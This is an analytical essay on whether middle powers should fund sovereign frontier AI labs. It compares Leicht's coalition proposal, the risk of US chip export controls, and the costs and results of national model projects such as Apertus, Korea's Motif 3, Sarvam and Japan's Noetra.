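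Forethought, a research group, thinks US allies have leverage because the US needs them in its competition with China, but acknowledges that it would be hard to make sure Washington rewarded them. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, thinks integration with American labs would make Europe more dependent. She also rejects the idea that all value in AI comes from frontier models. If she is right about that, Europe needs neither a $500 billion lab nor an access deal that requires major concessions.

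### Starting small or staying behind

Chatham House recommends that middle powers with strong industries specialise in one part of the AI supply chain and try to become indispensable there. The aim is influence, which doesn't require a frontier model. Others hope that a small lab might find a better method than today's large models. Leicht considers such research a reasonable side bet but a poor main strategy, because a lab with more computers and researchers would probably find the new method first. He is surely right that a small programme is unlikely to reach the frontier.

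The case for a fast follower is harder to dismiss, but Leicht offers two arguments against it. A follower that does all its own research needs almost as much money as a leader and gets a worse product. A follower that learns from the leaders' models is cheaper, but it can keep up only while it has access to them. If the US government cut off that access, the follower would fall behind when its country needed it most. It would also have weaker AI agents to help with its own research, so the gap could grow.

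Abecassis and colleagues add that a follower earns less than a leader and so needs continuing subsidies, and that businesses using a weaker model lose some productivity. An open-source follower might also annoy the US government. Leicht points out that such a follower would make every new American capability, including the dangerous ones, available to anyone within months, and would undercut the companies that paid for the research.

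These arguments show that a follower can't replace a frontier lab in Leicht's worst case, but it might still help in milder ones, such as the brief interruption in June. *Against Comparative Advantage* makes this case for national models as a fallback that is always available, while American frontier models remain the first choice. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* similarly recommends combining less advanced national models with several import deals.

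### Withheld chips and departing members

Leicht's project would depend on American chips, and he expects the US government to consider stopping the sales. Restricting the export of frontier models would make little sense if the US still sold foreigners the chips to build their own. The government has been more lenient with China partly because a ban might speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. Leicht sees no such risk with Europe, which would go without the chips.

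Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", under which the coalition would respond to Washington stopping the chips by withholding the machines, materials and memory that American chip companies need. That threat would give Nvidia, which already likes having many customers, a strong reason to argue for the project. He also thinks American officials might not take the project seriously enough to block it until most of the chips had arrived.

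The coalition's weak point is its membership, because much of the memory and equipment comes from South Korea and Japan, which Leicht doesn't expect to join at the start. The core coalition would have to rely mainly on ASML, which has provided little leverage, according to guywj. A government planning to spend $500 billion would want better evidence that the shield works.

If the chips never came, the coalition would not have to pay for the largest item in the budget. But it might already have spent much of the other $211 billion on staff, company purchases and political support, and it would have few computers. It could limit that loss by securing binding chip contracts before hiring thousands of people, although an export order can override a contract.

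Members could also leave under American pressure. Leicht thinks the United States might offer Britain large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls. Locking in the money at the start and restricting when members can sell their shares in the lab would make leaving expensive. But neither measure can force a country to keep supplying electricity, sharing research or joining in retaliation against the United States.

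### When owning a frontier model would be worth the price

In October 2026, Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described four possible futures for middle powers: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. The futures depend on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", their term for how far the best models are ahead of open or cheap alternatives.

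If the gap is small, owning a frontier lab gives a country little that it couldn't get by running an open model on its own machines. This holds even when progress is fast, because the difficulty then is adapting businesses and public services quickly enough. If the gap is large and progress is slow, ownership is more valuable. Governments would also have time to negotiate access, and a coalition would have a better chance of catching up because the frontier would be moving more slowly.

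Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, proposes another test based on whether models become interchangeable and whether they stay expensive to build. If models become interchangeable, a country can switch suppliers, so very high training costs are a reason to let others pay for training. If models remain distinct but become cheap to build, countries can afford specialised models of their own. A project on Leicht's scale makes sense only if models are both distinct and expensive.

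That matches Winter-Levy's Chokepoint World, where progress is fast and the gap is large. In that scenario, a few American companies have systems that nobody else can copy, and US security agencies limit who may use them. Signs of this appeared in June 2026, when the government also temporarily stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly. A customer who had arranged to switch from Anthropic to OpenAI might therefore not have had access to the newest models from either.

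A finance minister could value ownership as insurance. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of Chokepoint World, and an even chance that Leicht's project would succeed in it. The project then has a 10 percent chance of being both needed and successful. It costs 1.9 percent of one year's GDP, so it is worth funding if exclusion from frontier AI would cost the members at least 19 percent of a year's GDP in total, or about 2 percent a year for a decade. A loss that large would seem plausible to someone who expects AI to transform economic growth, but someone who expects open models to keep up would put the chance of Chokepoint World much lower and refuse to pay.

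An even chance of success may be too generous. The project would be most valuable to its members in Chokepoint World, but the United States stays ahead in that world partly by controlling chip exports, so members would also be least able to buy the machines they need. Winter-Levy advises some middle powers in that world to hold a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. Such leverage is also useful in almost every other future.

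## What state-backed model projects have produced so far

Switzerland, South Korea, India and Japan have all committed public money to language models, but none has yet paid for a training run as large as Grok 4's. Switzerland and South Korea have paid for a second round of training, though on a much smaller scale than the frontier labs.

### Switzerland

Apertus is the best documented of these models. The federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it on 2 September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained both from scratch on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages, and excluded websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., *Apertus*, 2025). They published the training data and code along with the models.

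Training the larger model took 6.74×10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million chip-hours, on up to 4,096 chips with roughly the peak speed of an H100. That is 32 percent utilisation, near the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume. So a public team can run a few thousand chips efficiently, although this doesn't show that it could do the same with 100,000.

Training language models on Alps, a supercomputer that also runs climate and weather models, took a lot of engineering. In *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) report that the project's web crawling looked like a cyberattack to internet providers, and that preparing the text slowed down storage for other scientists. Even if all 10,752 of Alps's most suitable chips did nothing else, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than four years.

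The universities used a public machine, so there was no market price for the computing. At $2 per chip-hour, the 70-billion-parameter run would have cost about $12 million. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a much smaller European model, uses a similar price of €2, though for an older chip. Christoph writes that Apertus took more than 10 million chip-hours, which would cost more than $20 million at the same $2 rate, but EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* gives that number of chip-hours as the starting allocation for the whole national programme.

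Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million to train, 41 times as much as the Apertus run and 25 times as much as the full 10 million hours. Neither Swiss figure includes staff costs. The wider initiative also has 20 million Swiss francs (about $25 million) for 2025 to 2028, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*.

It is harder to say how far Apertus was from the frontier in ability. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gives no current score because the model has no public interface for its tests, according to its page *Apertus 70B Instructの知能、性能、料金の分析*. CloudPrice's *Apertus 70B Instruct* lists a score of 7.7 on an "Intelligence Index" but doesn't give the index's version, so the score can't safely be compared with others. But the gap was large. The Apertus team acknowledges that models with published data trail other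 downloadable models, which trail the best closed ones.

Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in an announcement by the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents, and a Basel news site uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Christoph would therefore pay for Apertus from the research budget and not count it as spending on sovereignty. That seems right, since a ministry could have rented a stronger model for much less than it costs to train one.

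The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It can understand images and sound, and it reasons better than its predecessor. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team continued training the existing models instead of starting again. This took roughly 2 million chip-hours, or $4 million at the same price. Switzerland's second round cost about a third as much as its first, while frontier labs usually spend more on each new generation.

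More updates should follow. The national programme awarded 8.5 million chip-hours in its third round of large projects and has opened a fourth, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *4th Call for Large Projects*. Many research projects share those hours, and even if Apertus received all of them, they would cost only $17 million.

### South Korea

South Korea's competition comes closer to testing whether public money can buy a leading model, because the government originally wanted a model with about 95 percent of the performance of the world's best. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that in the first round the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams. The government also spent about $45 million on data and offered each team $1.4 million to recruit researchers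 from abroad, but only the start-up Upstage accepted the recruitment money.

The teams had to train their own models. In January 2026 the government eliminated the weakest team, NC AI, and then disqualified Naver for using image and sound processing components from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. Naver said it could replace the components at any time. The government held another contest to fill the empty place and chose Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees.

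The four remaining teams released new models in July. The table gives their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of reasoning, knowledge and practical work. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports the exact score for Motif and the lower limit for all four, and Kan and colleagues report the approximate score for Upstage.

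| Team | Model | Score | Result in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | About 37 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | Above 31 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | Above 31 | Advanced |

The leading American models scored 61 to 63 at the time, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). Motif 3 reached 75 percent of the top score and ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. Money Today puts the 95 percent target at 57 points, but 95 percent of 63 is about 60.

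A percentage of an index score is a crude measure of ability. Kan and colleagues found that a ten-point gap usually corresponds to a clear step up in what models can do. Motif 3 was more than one such step behind the frontier, and the other Korean models were more than two steps behind.

Kan and colleagues estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million, which is 3 percent of the estimate for Grok 4's final run alone. Motif had access to 768 Nvidia B200 chips and had raised $17 million from investors. For a middle power, this is the most encouraging figure in the comparison, because it suggests that a state can buy a respectable model for very little. But the estimate excludes salaries, and Motif could learn from years of published research that other companies had paid for. A small team can also tune a model to do well on well-known tests.

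The government eliminated Motif anyway. Test scores counted for 40 points out of 100, experts' opinions for 35 and users' opinions for 25. Motif came first on the tests but last with both experts and users. The vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said its model was less usable and less widely applicable than the others. Kan and colleagues point out that the user tests weren't blind, so LG and SK Telecom may have benefited from their famous names. They add that some of the experts worried about foreign investors taking Motif's technology abroad, and that without support the company may now have to leave South Korea to find money and chips.

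Herald Economy's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026) reports that by September the government had put about 200 billion won ($138 million) into the contest and was reconsidering it. The contest will continue, with two finalists due in February, but the ministry now also wants a separate frontier programme costing 4.7 trillion won (about $3.2 billion at the exchange rate used earlier), nine times the budget promised for the contest. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips and 800 billion won is for training data. The 3.9 trillion won comes to about $270,000 per chip, so it presumably covers much more than the chips.

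In October this was still a budget request. 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*, reports that the ministry planned to invite bids as soon as parliament passed the 2027 budget. The government would invest in return for shares and require companies to add their own money. 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*, puts total investment at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from private investors. If fully raised, that would be about $11 billion, or roughly one year of the flat programme costed earlier.

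The ministry has lowered its aim while raising its budget. Ryu said competing on equal terms with American companies was unrealistic, but the new programme could aim to come close to the best Chinese models, as 안 (2026) reports in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*. He also said the 1,000 chips per team provided in the contest would not be enough to keep up with the frontier.

### India and Japan

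India's best-known project, run by the start-up Sarvam, is smaller. Sarvam built one of its earlier models, Sarvam-M, on a downloadable model from the French company Mistral. In February 2026 it presented two models that it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters and an emphasis on Indian languages.

Sarvam's subsidised allotment of about 18 million chip-hours limited how large these models' training runs could be. Even if Sarvam had used every hour on a single run at 35 percent utilisation, that run would have been about 1/22 the size of Grok 4's. A larger successor would need a new source of computing power, and the planned second IndiaAI Mission has other priorities.

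Japan's trillion-yen effort is too recent to judge by its models. *Against Comparative Advantage* names SoftBank, Sony and Honda among the companies behind the national foundation model initiative. Noetra's planned cluster of about 27,500 chips would need around 20 months for a training run the size of Grok 4's if the chips were H100s, and less time if they were newer. Japan could therefore attempt a run that Switzerland and India could not, but the leading models will have advanced by the time it finishes.

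### The four records compared

| Project | Public support | Computing | Release | Distance from the frontier | Next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland | Time on a public supercomputer | 6 million chip-hours, about $12 million | September 2025 | A seventy-fourth of Grok 4's training compute | Apertus 1.5, about $4 million |
| Motif 3, South Korea | Loan of 768 chips | About $15 million, including experiments | July 2026 | 47 points, against 61 to 63 | None for Motif; $3.2 billion requested for a new programme |
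| Sarvam, India | 40 percent of a $27 million computing bill | At most 18 million chip-hours | February 2026 | At most a twenty-second of Grok 4's training compute | Second mission with other priorities |
| Noetra, Japan | Reported plan for 1 trillion yen over five years | About 27,500 chips planned | In preparation | Too early to measure | Part of the five-year plan |

These four projects can't show what a well-funded public lab would achieve, because they had different aims and no government paid for a frontier training run. Switzerland wanted an open model for research, and India mainly wanted models for its own languages. The projects do show that public money can produce a competent model, and that governments can sustain a second round when each round costs a few million dollars. They don't show whether governments would approve a second round at $10 billion.

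Many other "national" models are evidence of even less, because their makers started from foreign models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think build on Alibaba's Qwen. Building on a foreign model is often a sensible way to get a useful model cheaply, but the country still relies on foreign developers for the next one.

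### Money without a secure lead

Having far more money doesn't guarantee a leading model. Elon Musk's xAI had the most expensive training run with a published estimate and the largest known data centre. Yet in May 2026 its owner, SpaceX, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an earlier data centre, to Anthropic. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. If they were all as fast as H100s, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about eleven weeks.

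According to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?*, Musk said that xAI didn't need all of its capacity. Anthropic's rent to SpaceX has since grown, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that it will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything in the contracts. Anthropic already accounted for 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*.

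xAI built the machines, but a rival had more customers for their computing power. xAI still runs its own models on the larger Colossus 2, although Anthropic also rents some of the chips there, and either side can give notice on the contracts from early 2027. According to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026), SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the quarter, partly because of these rentals. A state with a disappointing lab could also recover money by renting out its chips, but this would not give it the independence it had set out to buy.

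Meta had the money to try again after Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers despite the company's enormous data centres. It reorganised its AI work, hired researchers from rivals at great expense, and released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, a year after Llama 4. A public lab with a similar setback would have to explain it to parliament before starting again.

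The American start-up Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in its first funding round, more than a hundred times what Motif has raised in total. But Kan and colleagues rank Motif 3 comfortably ahead of Thinking Machines' Inkling model and Nvidia's best open model, though they note that open models aren't either company's main business. The comparison still suggests that a capable, focused team matters a great deal at this level of spending. It doesn't show that such a team could reach the frontier without more money, and Motif hasn't reached it.

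### The steelworks argument

Early results may be a poor guide to what an industry can become. *Against Comparative Advantage* makes this case with the steelmaker POSCO, which South Korea would never have built if its government had considered only the country's existing strengths. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea to concentrate on machinery, because the country had no iron ore, little capital and few skilled steelworkers. The advice led the US Export-Import Bank to refuse POSCO a loan. By 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer, and by 1985 its production costs were below those of Japan's Nippon Steel.

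The essay's author once worked on AI for the British government and helped decide against a national "BritGPT", so they don't automatically support such projects. There are signs of the same kind of learning in AI. In June 2025 Motif released its first model trained from scratch, with only 2.6 billion parameters. A year later it had the best model outside the two leading countries. Ryu also said the gap between the Korean entries and the world's best had narrowed since the first round.

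But POSCO was trying to match a product that changed slowly. Suppose a state starts with a $12 million run, like Apertus's, and wants to fund a $490 million one, like Grok 4's. If the cost of a frontier run stayed the same for twelve years, the time between the World Bank's two judgements, the state would have to increase its spending by 36 percent a year, which is demanding but possible. If that cost instead grew 2.4-fold a year, the state would have to multiply its spending by five every year to catch up in five years, and the last run would cost $39 billion.

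Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University makes the same point about South Korea's new programme. In Lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026), he says the original contest was also supposed to produce a frontier model, but "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". A steelworks also keeps producing for decades, so its owner can recover the cost of learning from later sales, whereas a lab keeps its experienced staff but its model loses most of its value when a better one appears. The steelworks analogy would work better if frontier spending levelled off, because latecomers would then have time to catch up.

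POSCO is also only one case, and it is famous because it succeeded. Many protected industries never became competitive, and a fair test of the argument would include them.

*Against Comparative Advantage* proposes fallback models that would only have to improve on the best downloadable ones, not compete at the frontier. That goal is much more realistic, which strengthens the infant-industry argument. But downloadable models keep improving too. Epoch AI reported in June that the best of them had been about four months behind the best closed models since January. A national model further behind than that is useful mainly to people who don't trust the Chinese alternatives, or who expect them to stop being free. Both concerns are reasonable. Alibaba has kept its two latest Qwen models closed, and businesses that earn more than $20 million a year from selling access to models need a separate agreement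 to offer Moonshot's Kimi K3.

An infant industry also needs a government that keeps supporting the companies that improve. South Korea kept supporting POSCO after foreign lenders refused to help, but it dropped Motif from the AI competition about six months after admitting the company.
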